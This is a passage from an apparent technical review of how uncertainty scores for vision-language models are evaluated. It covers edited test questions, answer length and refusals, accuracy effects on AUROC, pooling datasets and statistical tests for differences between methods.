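The hallucination consistency coefficient (HCC) connects the two purposes by asking whether the score rises most where an edit causes an error. For each pair, ΔU is the change in the score, and H is 1 if the answer went from right to wrong and 0 otherwise. HCC is the correlation between them:

HCC = (mean ΔU where H = 1 − mean ΔU where H = 0) / s × √(q(1 − q)),

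where s is the standard deviation of all the changes and q is the share of pairs with H = 1. Suppose the score rises by 0.5 on average where an answer turns wrong and by 0.2 elsewhere, and s is 0.6. If 20% of answers turn wrong, HCC is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If only 2% do, the same difference gives 0.07. A low HCC can therefore mean that the score tracks errors poorly or that the edit caused few of them.

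This test used CLEVR because its scene descriptions determine the right answers, but 138 of the 600 questions still had wrong or ambiguous labels and had to be discarded. Measured accuracy also depended on the correctness function. Searching each answer for the reference would have put Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on unedited counting questions at 12.7%, whereas a program that handled number words put it at 98.7%.

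Combining seven models, ten edits, four types of question and up to nine scores gave 1,902 usable conditions. HCC was significantly positive in 693 of them (36%) and significantly negative in 115. Chance alone would produce about 48 of each, so the link is real but weak, with a median HCC of 0.14. There were also fewer significant results because 597 conditions had fewer than ten new errors.

AUROC does not depend on how many answers turn wrong. Among answers that were right before the edit, the change in the score separated those that turned wrong from the rest with a median AUROC of 0.60. The score after the edit alone reached 0.69, and this figure is more relevant to a deployed system, which receives only one version of each question.

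About 80% of the new errors by Gemini 3.8 Flash involved answers cut short by its output limit. Without these answers, the median AUROC of the score change fell from 0.66 to 0.50, which is chance level, so the score change had mostly been detecting cut-off answers.

### Answer length and refusals

Answer length was a strong baseline on the VizWiz sets. The table shows how well different signals separate the image set from the clean set. For the length-controlled column, Wang and colleagues calculated AUROC in two ways, once by comparing answers of equal length and once by removing the length trend they found among clean answers. They kept the lower of the two values and report the best of four sampling-based scores.

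| Model | Length alone | Semantic entropy | Best score, length controlled | Refusals, image / clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 71% / 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 63% / 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 46% / 2% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 19% / 2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 8% / 1% |

Answer length works best for the models that refuse most, because a sentence explaining that the photo is too blurry has more words than a product name. The measure is crude, though, because it counts only the words in the first 20 tokens, and 84% of Gemma's answers to the VizWiz questions reached that limit. For those answers, length is the number of words that fit into 20 tokens. Refusals in plain English presumably fit more words than answers with brand names, which take several tokens each.

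Controlling for length can also remove too much, because a refusal is itself a useful sign of uncertainty. The control tests only whether the score adds anything to that sign, and the result can depend on how the evaluator measures length. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, using full answers instead of the first 20 tokens raises the result from 0.51 to 0.66.

Refusals may also explain why P(true) had an AUROC of only 0.29 for detecting poor images on Gemma 4 12B, which means that the model was usually more confident about the poor ones. If the model has just answered that the image is too blurry, it is right to rate that answer as true. Adding "Answer with a short phrase" to the prompt made refusals rarer, and the AUROC rose to 0.79. With this prompt, the best score on Gemma's image set also outperformed length, with 0.88 against 0.82.

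### Replacing the right option with "none"

An evaluator can remove the right answer from a multiple-choice question without changing the image. Fazla and colleagues tested 12 VLMs and eight scores on two altered versions of 1,680 medical questions. In one version, they added the option "None of the options is correct" and kept the right answer. In the other, they replaced the right answer with this option, which made the new option correct.

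Adding the option lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Replacing the right answer lowered accuracy by 12.3 to 32.7 points, yet average uncertainty rarely rose and sometimes fell. As a result, expected calibration error grew by up to 38.7 points.

Ten of the 12 models ended up with accuracies below 18%, including Molmo-7B at 1.6%. Random guessing would have reached at least 20%, since no question had more than five options. These models seem to avoid the "none" option itself, and the test partly measures that tendency.

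A flat average is also less surprising given that every model had answered more than half of the original questions wrongly. In those cases, the option it had chosen remained in the altered question, so there was little reason to expect its uncertainty to change. The cases where the model had originally answered correctly are more worrying, because the alteration removed its chosen option and it often picked a wrong one with similar confidence.

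Uncertainty scores on the original question partly predict which right answers will turn wrong. In 85 of 96 combinations of model and score, answers that flipped when "none" replaced the right option had started with significantly higher uncertainty. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the NLL of the option token predicted flips from right to wrong with an AUROC of 0.80 when "none" was added to the existing options and 0.65 when it replaced the right one. GPT-4.1-Mini's results were similar (0.77 and 0.63). When "none" replaced the right option, the AUROC was close to or below chance in 12 of the 96 combinations.

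This helps an evaluator find fragile answers in a test set. It would not protect a clinician who forgets to list the right diagnosis, because the model would then never receive the original question.

### Asking the model to abstain

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that it may decline to answer. Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, found that this works very well on some images and hardly at all on others. In the study's 2025 preprint, *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, they had VLMs sort increasingly noisy photos into ten everyday categories, such as cats and trucks. When one extra sentence told the models to return "unknown" for ambiguous images, they rejected more photos as the noise grew and were much more accurate on those they still classified.

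The same approach worked for photos that belonged to none of the ten categories. GPT-4o-mini rejected 97% of them, and 96% of its rejections were justified. It failed on heart traces (ECGs). In a test that mixed 1,000 real ECGs with 500 images of random lines, GPT-4o-mini rejected all the random lines, which is perfect recall, but only 36% of its rejections were justified. It must therefore have rejected about 890 of the real ECGs as well, which recall alone would not show.

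On 5,000 photos of galaxies, accuracy fell as human annotators disagreed more about the shape, and letting the models abstain barely helped. Wang and Nalisnick suggest a way to predict this without labels. The model describes each image 20 times, and a separate network measures how much the descriptions differ. The descriptions varied more as the researchers added noise to everyday photos, and they varied most for the rejected photos. For galaxies, the variation did not change with annotator disagreement, probably because the models have too little knowledge of galaxies to detect the ambiguity.

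These results look more favorable than those of Seifi and colleagues, whose models rarely abstained despite giving many wrong answers. The difference in purpose may explain much of the gap. Heavy noise in an image gives a model a visible reason to decline, which a model that misreads a clear chart doesn't have.

### Edited questions and real ones

Edited questions allow a fair comparison because each differs from its original in only one respect, whereas real unclear questions differ from clear ones in many ways. On 84% of the cross-modal items in VLM-UQBench, but none of the clean ones, most crowd workers attributed the differing answers to synonyms. Wang and colleagues had to test separately whether wording explained their cross-modal results, and they found no evidence that it did.

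The price of this control is that the edit may not do what its designer intended. When one of the researchers behind *Certainly Uncertain* checked about 6,000 test items with erased objects, some 1,200 turned out to be invalid. If a fifth of the supposedly unanswerable questions still have an answer, and the score treats them like the originals, even a perfect detector reaches an AUROC of only

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

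Edits can also be too easy to detect, as random lines are among ECGs, or a black patch where an object used to be.

VLM-UQBench allows a rough comparison of edited and real questions. The two broadly agree for poor images, since uncertainty scores usually rise after an edit and also separate real blurred photos from clean ones. They disagree for ambiguity. Semantic entropy detected real items with cross-modal ambiguity with an AUROC of at least 0.66 on every model, but edits to the fit between image and question seldom changed the scores by more than sampling noise. Testing only on edited questions would therefore have understated how well the scores detect ambiguity.

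Edited sets also contain a preset share of unanswerable questions, often half. The error rate at a given cutoff depends on that share, so predicting errors in use requires a sample of real questions to estimate how many have no answer. Edits are more useful for testing what affects a score, provided that people first check a sample of them.

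## Why the best method changes from one dataset to another

Seifi and colleagues found that kernel language entropy (KLE) ranked answers far better than P(true) on MM-Vet, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.63. On FSVQA, P(true) did better, with 0.72 against KLE's 0.68. Both tests used the same models and judge, so the change must come from the questions, the kind of answer they call for, or chance.

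The twelve models are InternVL2, InternVL3.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL, each in three sizes (about 2 billion, 7 to 8 billion, and 26 to 72 billion parameters). The researchers sorted the scores into three families: verbalized (abstention, stated confidence and P(true)), token-level (entropy and NLL) and semantic (semantic entropy, KLE and two variants that also alter the input).

They repeated the tests with three random seeds and grouped their six question sets by expected answer length. ScienceQA, MMMU and MM-Vet call for short answers, FSVQA calls for one sentence, and LLaVA-Bench and the long-answer run of MM-Vet make up the long group.

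### Answer length

These are average AUROCs over the twelve models. Token entropy here is the maximum over the answer's tokens, measured at temperature 1.

| Score | Short | One sentence | Long | All six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| P(true) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| KLE, ten samples | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

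Token entropy gets much worse as answers get longer, which is the clearest effect of length in Seifi and colleagues' table. KLE came first or second in every length group among all the methods they compared. It was slightly ahead of token entropy even on short answers, where token entropy's advantage is that it needs two model runs instead of eleven. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that the best family of methods depends on answer length, with token entropy best for short answers, verbalized scores for single sentences and semantic scores for long answers.

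As a rough calculation, suppose that 2% of tokens have high entropy only because the model could have used different wording. A three-token answer then has a 6% chance of containing at least one such token, and a 100-token answer has an 87% chance. The maximum entropy is therefore high for most long answers, whether or not they are correct. Taking the mean doesn't help much, because a single decisive token has only a hundredth of the weight in a 100-token answer.

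Semantic entropy can underestimate uncertainty when answers are short, because the sampled answers often have the same meaning. On ScienceQA, ten samples had only 1.4 different meanings on average. If a model gives one option a probability of 0.88 and another 0.12, all ten samples agree 28% of the time. Semantic entropy is then zero, even though the token entropy is 0.37.

This explanation is incomplete, as the results for each dataset show.

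| Question set | Accuracy | Meanings in ten samples | Token entropy | P(true) | KLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 84.9% | 1.4 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| MMMU | 45.8% | 2.3 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| MM-Vet | 55.4% | 5.6 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| FSVQA | 68.7% | 5.2 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| MM-Vet, long answers | 54.6% | 5.5 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 56.6% | 5.4 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

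Samples agree far more often on the two multiple-choice sets than on MM-Vet, although all three call for short answers. On MM-Vet, short answers had as many different meanings as long ones, so agreement seems to depend more on the presence of answer options than on length. Semantic entropy can still be useful when samples often agree, provided the model is usually right when they do. Its AUROC on ScienceQA was 0.79, the same as token entropy's. A score that recorded only whether all samples agreed would reach 0.79 if, for example, samples disagreed on 80% of the questions the model got wrong and 22% of those it got right.

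Results also differ among the datasets in the short group. Token entropy beat KLE by 0.04 on MMMU but trailed it by 0.07 on MM-Vet. P(true) ranged from 0.63 to 0.77 across the three short datasets, a wider spread than across the three length groups.

The evidence for single-sentence answers is even more limited, because it comes from 200 questions in one dataset. On FSVQA, P(true) had an AUROC of 0.83 with Qwen2-VL-2B and 0.86 with Qwen2-VL-72B. With the nine InternVL and Qwen3-VL models, it averaged about 0.68, which is no better than KLE's average over all twelve models. P(true)'s lead on sentence-length answers may therefore come mostly from its results with Qwen2-VL.

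### What else differs between the datasets

Datasets that differ in answer length also differ in other ways. The multiple-choice prompts included an instruction to give only the option's number, while FSVQA and LLaVA-Bench questions had no extra instruction. The judge compared option numbers on ScienceQA and free text on LLaVA-Bench. The semantic entropy method also varied slightly, because the researchers grouped multiple-choice answers by the chosen option but used a language model to compare the meanings of other answers. With six question sets and at least six differences between them, no statistical analysis of the averages can identify which difference matters.

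| What differs | Why it matters | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of options | With fewer options, more right answers are lucky guesses | Compare questions with equally many options, or remove the options |
| Error rate | Marking errors distort AUROC most on very easy and very hard datasets | Correct for marking errors, and compare scores within one dataset |
| Domain | A model may know too little about a subject to notice its mistakes | Keep the format and prompt fixed and vary only the subject |
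| Prompt | Instructions affect answer length and refusals | Use the same wording for all datasets |
| Judge | Long answers leave more room for marking errors | Mark the stored answers again with other judges |

The type of input can also reverse how a score ranks right and wrong answers. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) tested models that accept sound as well as images and text. On the audio questions, scores based on agreement between sampled answers tended to assign higher confidence to wrong answers than to right ones. A measure of the spread of the answers' embeddings avoided this problem, but it fell to chance level on questions that combined sound and images.

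#### One question set, two answer lengths

The MM-Vet results are the best evidence on length because Seifi and colleagues used the same 218 questions, photos and reference answers twice and changed only the instruction.

| Score | Short answers | Long answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.74 | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| P(true) | 0.63 | 0.73 | +0.10 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.72 | +0.01 |
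| KLE | 0.81 | 0.75 | −0.06 |
| Verbal abstention | 0.66 | 0.53 | −0.13 |

P(true) was 0.11 behind token entropy when models gave short answers and 0.16 ahead of it when they gave long ones. The researchers suggest that a complete answer gives the model more to judge than a single word does. Verbal abstention got worse with long answers because asking for them made models reply "unknown" less often, on 3.3% of questions instead of 16.8%.

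This control is good but not perfect. The researchers describe accuracy as unchanged, which is true only of the average (55.4% and 54.6%). Qwen2-VL-7B gained 10.8 points with long answers, while the three Qwen3-VL models lost 8 to 9 points each. These losses probably occurred because the researchers limited answers to 170 tokens. The Qwen3-VL models reached that limit on almost all long answers, so some of their replies may have stopped before the conclusion.

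Cut-off answers could distort the comparison, because a model may call an answer false simply because it is unfinished. But the other nine models show nearly the same changes, with token entropy down by about 0.17 and P(true) up by about 0.10. Answer length, or something that comes with it such as the number of separate claims, therefore changes which of these two scores is better.

The researchers also tested format by removing the answer options from ScienceQA and MMMU, but this test is harder to interpret. They conclude from it that length matters and format does not, because the same three scores led in both versions. However, token entropy ranked first with options and KLE ranked first without them. Removing the options also made the questions much harder and eliminated lucky guesses, so the test did not change format alone.

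When new model runs are impractical, an evaluator can control for length in existing results, as Wang and colleagues did on VizWiz. With that control, the best sampling-based score still detected unclear questions with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.81 on the three models they analyzed most closely, so length did not explain those results.

#### Choosing a score by answer length

If the best score depends on answer length, choosing the score by length should help. Seifi and colleagues tested a rule that uses token entropy for answers of up to five words and P(true) for longer ones. It matched the average AUROC of using KLE everywhere (0.74) but needed two model runs instead of eleven. They then ran the model once more with the option to abstain, and flagged the answer whenever it abstained. This raised AUROC to 0.79 but hardly changed coverage at 20% risk.

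The improvement in ranking thus came from adding abstention, while choosing by length saved computation. The team designed the rule after seeing how the scores performed on these six question sets, so it needs a test on datasets that weren't used to design it.

### Model size

The best score can also depend on the models tested. Larger models are better at judging their own answers, most clearly on long answers, where P(true) overtakes KLE.

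| AUROC on long answers | 2 billion | 7–8 billion | 26–72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| P(true) | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| KLE | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Researchers who tested only small models would therefore recommend KLE for long answers, while those who tested only large models would recommend P(true), which also requires much less computation.

Across all six question sets, P(true) improved more in some model families than in others, rising from 0.61 to 0.74 in InternVL2 but only from 0.71 to 0.74 in InternVL3.5. Among the four largest models, P(true) averaged 0.75 and KLE about 0.74. This small lead comes entirely from Qwen3-VL-32B, where KLE dropped to 0.68; the two scores were practically equal on the other three models.

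### Do scores fail where the model fails?

Fazla and colleagues argue instead that the main predictor of a score's quality is how accurately the model answers the questions, and that scores fail where a clinician would need them most.

Their benchmark contains 1,680 multiple-choice questions from GMAI-MMBench, each with two to five options. It has 210 questions for each of eight imaging types: CT, MRI, X-ray, endoscopy, histopathology, microscopy, dermoscopy and fundus photography, which shows the back of the eye. Twelve VLMs answered every question ten times in each of up to four option orders, and the majority answer counted. The team compared eight scores: three versions of NLL, two measures of agreement between samples, two measures of how spread out the answers' embeddings are, and one score that combines sampling with token probabilities.

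The most accurate model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, answered 69.3% of the MRI questions correctly, but only 34.2% of the endoscopy questions and 32.3% of the histopathology questions. Ranking and calibration were also best on MRI of all the imaging types. On endoscopy and histopathology, expected calibration error was around 0.40 and almost every score had an AUROC below 0.60, with the NLL of the option token close to that value. For every score, the gap between MRI and histopathology was larger than the overall gap between the best and worst scores.

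#### How strong the link with accuracy is

For each of the 96 pairings of model and score, Fazla and colleagues computed the correlation between accuracy and AUROC across the eight imaging types. The correlation was at least 0.5 in 74 pairings, but it was close to zero for semantic entropy with MedGemma-4B (0.055) and negative for option-token NLL with Molmo-7B (−0.495).

The researchers advise caution because each correlation is based on eight points. A correlation of 0.5 from eight points has a 95% interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.9, so most of the individual values are weak evidence, and the negative result for Molmo-7B could be chance. The 74 pairings are not independent, since all eight scores for a model rank the same answers and all twelve models were tested on the same questions. The overall direction is credible, but the evidence for it is weaker than 74 independent pairings would give.

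Lucky guesses could produce much of the pattern. Suppose all questions have four options and the model guesses blindly when it does not know the answer. If a is its accuracy and k the share of answers it knows, then

k = (a − 0.25)/0.75.

Let A be the chance that a wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a known one. Comparisons between lucky guesses and wrong answers again count half, so the measured value is

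AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5) × k/a.

Now suppose the score is equally good at separating known answers from wrong ones on every imaging type, with A = 0.85.

| Accuracy | Share known | Expected AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 69.3% (MRI) | 59.1% | 0.80 |
| 47.0% (all types) | 29.3% | 0.72 |
| 34.2% (endoscopy) | 12.3% | 0.63 |
| 32.3% (histopathology) | 9.7% | 0.61 |

AUROC drops by 0.19 from MRI to histopathology although the score has not become worse. This estimate is rough, because the real questions have two to five options and vision-language models rarely guess blindly. Even so, it means that a low AUROC is weak evidence against a score when accuracy is near chance. This does little to help a clinician, though, for whom a lucky guess is as unreliable as a wrong answer.

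Calibration follows accuracy too, since an overconfident model looks better calibrated where it is more often right.

Flawed questions may also lower both accuracy and AUROC. Fazla and colleagues could not extract an option from 7.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's replies. When they examined such failures across models, they found questions that didn't match their options or image, were ambiguous, or had poor images. Refusals were concentrated in counting, severity grading and histopathology. A fairer comparison would use only checked questions with the same number of options and report how far accuracy exceeds chance.

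#### Why other studies find a weaker link

Seifi and colleagues found that average AUROC ranged only from 0.67 to 0.75 over twelve models, although accuracy ranged from 48.0% to 70.7%. Their published figures still give a correlation of 0.59 between accuracy and AUROC, so their results agree with the medical study on the direction of the effect but differ on its size. For every ten points of accuracy, AUROC rises by about 0.02 in their data, while the AUROC of option-token NLL rises by about 0.12 across the twelve medical models.

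Guessing accounts for part of this. Under the same assumptions as in the table, guessing would raise AUROC by about 0.07 for every ten points of accuracy when accuracy is near 40%, which is typical of the medical models. The effect is less than half as large near 60%, and it disappears on free-form questions, which make up four of the six datasets in the other study.

The two studies also compare different things. One compares a single model's results on MRI and histopathology, where the questions differ. The other compares stronger and weaker models on the same questions, where the stronger models make different errors that may be harder to detect. It also averages over six question sets and three scores, which hides differences among them. A score can therefore work much worse on a model's weak subjects even if stronger and weaker models have similar average AUROC.

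The studies also do not settle whether the choice of method matters more than accuracy, because adding or dropping one poor method can change the answer. Seifi and colleagues report a range of 0.59 to 0.74 between methods, but this includes weak methods such as stated confidence. With only the best method from each family, the range is 0.67 to 0.74, about as wide as the range between models.

Evidence from text-only models suggests that the relationship between AUROC and accuracy depends on the uncertainty score. Miao and colleagues plotted AUROC against accuracy for 30 model-dataset pairs, with accuracies from 6.9% to 95.3%. Perplexity had a below-chance AUROC in several low-accuracy pairs. The AUROC of their own score stayed above chance in every pair and showed no steady decline toward either end of the accuracy range.

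### Pooling answers from different datasets

Pooling answers from datasets that differ in difficulty can make a useless confidence score look good. Suppose dataset A has 90 right and 10 wrong answers, all with a confidence of 0.9, and dataset B has 30 right and 70 wrong answers, all with a confidence of 0.5. AUROC is 0.5 within each dataset because every answer has the same confidence. Pooling the answers gives 9,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 6,300 of these pairs, the same confidence in 3,000 and lower confidence in 300, so the pooled AUROC is about 0.81.

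| Wrong answer from | Right answer from | Pairs | Credit, with ties counting half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 900 | 450 |
| B | B | 2,100 | 1,050 |
| B | A | 6,300 | 6,300 |
| A | B | 300 | 0 |
| Total | | 9,600 | 7,800 |

The pooled AUROC is 7,800/9,600 = 0.81, although the confidence indicates only which dataset an answer came from, not which answers within a dataset are right.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, gives the general formula:

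pooled AUROC = λ × within + (1 − λ) × between,

where λ is the share of pairs whose two answers come from the same group, and the other terms are the AUROCs for pairs from the same group and from different groups. Here λ is 0.31 and the formula gives 0.31 × 0.5 + 0.69 × 0.95 = 0.81. With ten datasets of equal size and accuracy, λ would be only 0.1, so the pooled figure would say very little about ranking within a dataset.

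Pooling can also make a score look worse, if its confidence is higher on the harder dataset. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) showed both effects in simulations of cancer detection. In one simulation, two datasets with a target AUROC of 0.7 each gave 0.85 when pooled, because the model's scores were higher overall in the dataset with more cancers.

A method can therefore have a higher AUROC than another on every dataset but a lower one when the datasets are pooled. In the example, a rival score with an AUROC of 0.70 on each dataset and on pairs across the two would do better than the constant confidences on both datasets, but worse when pooled (0.70 against 0.81). The pooled result also depends on the relative sizes of the datasets. If dataset A were ten times as large, with the same accuracy and confidence, the pooled AUROC of the constant confidences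 would fall to 0.69, almost the same as the rival's 0.70.

*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) compared four confidence scores for one image classifier on photos with 15 types of damage. In one case, the winning score lost its lead when the mix of photos changed. The results were inconclusive in three other cases.

Pooling probably explains one result in the study by Miao and colleagues. With Llama3-8B, P(true) had an average AUROC of 0.44 on two mathematics datasets and 0.50 on two reasoning datasets, but 0.79 on a mixture of one dataset from each pair, GSM8K and TheoremQA. If it had reached 0.79 on each of those datasets separately, its AUROCs on the other two would have to be about 0.09 and 0.21 to produce those averages, which is implausibly low. More likely, its values were higher overall on GSM8K, whose school mathematics problems are much easier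 than TheoremQA's. Token entropy did better than P(true) on the separate mathematics datasets (0.60 against 0.44) but had an AUROC of only 0.48 on the mixture. The mixture mostly measures whether a method can tell which dataset is harder, although the researchers present it as a test of robustness to varied questions.

A single dataset can have the same problem on a smaller scale, because it also mixes easy and hard types of question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) had language models solve each problem several times and compared a token-level certainty score on right and wrong attempts. AUROC was 0.801 when the right and wrong attempts in each pair were at different questions, and 0.583 when they were at the same question. Across all pairs it was 0.799, because 99% of them compared different questions. Most VLM studies score only one answer per question, so they only compare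 answers to different questions, and a high AUROC may largely reflect how hard each question is. A score that tracks difficulty is still useful for deciding when to abstain, but it is not enough for choosing the best of several answers to the same question.

Pooling is the right choice if a system will receive a mixture of questions, cannot tell where they come from and must apply one cutoff to all of them. A score that is higher on harder types of question is then useful, and separate AUROCs would not measure this. But the test mixture has to resemble the one the system will receive, and benchmarks combined for convenience rarely do. Ghinassi and colleagues therefore use the average over their four question sets as their summary and report pooled results separately.

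An evaluator who pools datasets should include a baseline that uses each dataset's error rate as the uncertainty score for all its answers. In the example with A and B, this baseline also reaches 0.81, which shows that the confidence is uninformative. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) ran a comparable check on AI agents that attempted each task several times. A predictor that used only the difficulty of each task reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945. Predictors that used the agent's steps reached a pooled AUROC of 0.73 to 0.75, but only 0.50 to 0.54 when distinguishing failed attempts from successful ones at the same task.

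## Combining datasets and testing whether a difference is real

Park and colleagues tested uncertainty scores on LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers to the 218 questions in MM-Vet. They report an AUROC of 0.823 for VL-Uncertainty, which compares the answers to altered versions of the image and question, and 0.815 for their own score, VAUQ. To judge whether this gap of 0.008 is real, we need to know how much each value would change with a different set of 218 questions.

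### The margin of error of one AUROC

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a quick estimate of this movement. With w wrong answers, r right answers and an AUROC of A, the standard error (SE) follows from

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (w − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (r − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (wr)

Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

Q₁ approximates the chance that two random wrong answers both have a higher uncertainty score than one random right answer. Q₂ approximates the chance that one random wrong answer has a higher score than both of two random right answers.

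If LLaVA-1.5-7B got 68 of the 218 questions right, an AUROC of 0.815 has a standard error of 0.028 (Q₁ = 0.688, Q₂ = 0.732). The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 0.76 to 0.87. This margin of about 0.055 is seven times the published gap of 0.008, and shrinking it to the size of the gap would take more than 10,000 questions. The assumed accuracy hardly matters, since the standard error would be 0.029 if half the answers were right. The approximations for Q₁ and Q₂ matter a little more because they assume a certain shape for the two groups of scores, and swapping the groups gives a standard error of 0.034.

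But both methods scored the same answers, so the difference between their AUROCs is more precise than two separate intervals suggest. If the 218 questions include many obvious errors, both AUROCs rise. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) corrects for this using the correlation between the two AUROCs. The table shows this correction for two AUROCs, each with a standard error of 0.028.

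| Correlation between the two AUROCs | Standard error of the difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | ±0.079 |
| 0.5 | 0.028 | ±0.056 |
| 0.8 | 0.018 | ±0.035 |
| 0.9 | 0.013 | ±0.025 |

A gap of 0.008 would be significant only if the correlation were about 0.99, which is plausible for two versions of one score but not for two scores that work as differently as these.

A paired bootstrap gets the same kind of interval without assuming a shape for the scores:

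1. Draw 218 questions at random from the 218, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute both AUROCs on this draw and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this about 2,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

If the range excludes zero, the difference is significant at the 5% level. When a dataset contains several questions about the same image, or several edits of it, the evaluator should draw images and keep each image's questions and edits together, as Wang and colleagues did.

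Fazla and colleagues ran paired tests with 2,000 draws and bolded every method that was "statistically equivalent" to the best one. This is fairer than bolding only the highest number, but "equivalent" is too strong, because a test with few questions will also miss real differences. Their 1,680 questions are enough for some clear results. On Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the NLL of the option token led the next method by 0.052 in AUROC. The formula above gives a margin of error of about 0.036 even if the two AUROCs are uncorrelated.

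Most VLM datasets are smaller than that. Wang and colleagues state that the margins of 0.04 to 0.07 on their VizWiz sets are too wide to rank methods with close scores. Checking whether such intervals overlap is a common but overly strict test for a difference. For detecting poor images with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the interval is 0.60 to 0.73 for semantic entropy and 0.73 to 0.83 for answer length. These intervals touch, but the gap of 0.11 between the methods is larger than the margin of the difference, which is about 0.08 without correcting for pairing.

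### What the interval leaves out

A bootstrap over questions holds everything else fixed, including the sampled answers, the judge and the prompt, even though each of these could have been different.

The random seed seems to matter least. Seifi and colleagues ran everything with three seeds, and their average AUROCs had a standard deviation of at most 0.01 between seeds. Averaging over twelve models cancels much of the noise, so the AUROC of a single model on a single dataset will vary more.

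The sampling software can affect results far more than the seed. Wang and colleagues generated answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two versions of their sampler, both at temperature 0.7 and with the same limits on token choice. The AUROC of semantic entropy changed by at most 0.04, but that of other scores based on sampled answers changed by up to 0.17. Adding an instruction to answer briefly lowered the best AUROC for cross-modal ambiguity by 0.06 to 0.07 on the four models they tested this way. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that, for text-only models, the choice of a single judge can contribute a standard deviation of 0.04.

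An evaluator with several seeds and judges can include them in the bootstrap by picking one seed and one judge at random for each draw. This widens the interval, which then better reflects what another team would find. Prompts are harder to sample because there is no list of reasonable prompts to draw from. Repeating the main comparison with two or three prompts at least shows whether the top-ranked method changes with the wording.

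### How the mix of datasets picks the winner

Averaging over datasets reduces noise but requires choosing how to weight them. In the Seifi study, token entropy did better than P(true) on short answers (AUROC 0.75 against 0.69) but worse on single sentences (0.64 against 0.72) and long answers (0.57 against 0.72). Which method has the higher average therefore depends on how many datasets of each kind are included.

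| Suite | Token entropy | P(true) | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three short, one sentence, two long (as in the study) | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Four short, one long | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| The study's six sets, weighted by number of questions | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

With only short and long datasets, token entropy beats P(true) when more than 71% of them are short. The ranking changes only because of the mix of datasets, since the scores themselves stay the same. Kernel language entropy (KLE) is close to the top on every kind of answer, so it leads in all three rows and its lead is less sensitive to the mix.

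The last row shows that changing the weights can reverse the ranking of methods even when the datasets stay the same. Weighting each dataset's AUROC by its number of questions gives ScienceQA 57% of the total weight, and token entropy does well there. (This differs from pooling the answers, which also compares answers across datasets.) A dataset's size mostly reflects how cheap its questions were to collect, so it is a poor guide to how much its result should count.

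Equal weights have the opposite weakness, because a small dataset can add much of the noise. For a single model with the study's average accuracies, 84.9% on ScienceQA and 56.6% on LLaVA-Bench, the standard error of P(true)'s AUROC is about 0.016 on ScienceQA and 0.069 on LLaVA-Bench, which has 60 questions. LLaVA-Bench alone would contribute about half of the sampling variance in the equally weighted average of all six datasets. It is better to weight the datasets by the mix of questions the system will receive, for example 80% short answers and 20% long ones. If the evaluator has no particular use in mind, equal weights are reasonable as long as the evaluator fixes them before anyone sees the results and also publishes the results for each dataset.

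More fundamentally, averages of this kind may not mean much. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) points out that results from different domains may not be on a common scale, and that one extreme result can outweigh all the others. The scale problem applies to AUROC because grading errors and lucky guesses shrink the gaps between methods by different amounts on different datasets. A lead of 0.03 on an easy multiple-choice dataset may reflect a bigger advantage than a lead of 0.05 on free-form questions.

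The problem of extreme results also occurs in the data of Seifi and colleagues. KLE has an average lead of 0.03 over P(true). These are its leads on the six sets:

| ScienceQA | MMMU | MM-Vet | FSVQA | MM-Vet, long answers | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.18 | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Without MM-Vet's short answers, the average lead is zero. The published averages of 0.74 and 0.71 make the method look slightly better in general, but the results for each dataset show that it is much better on 218 questions and about equal elsewhere. Recomputing the average with each dataset left out in turn would reveal this and takes almost no effort.

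### Counting wins and ranking methods

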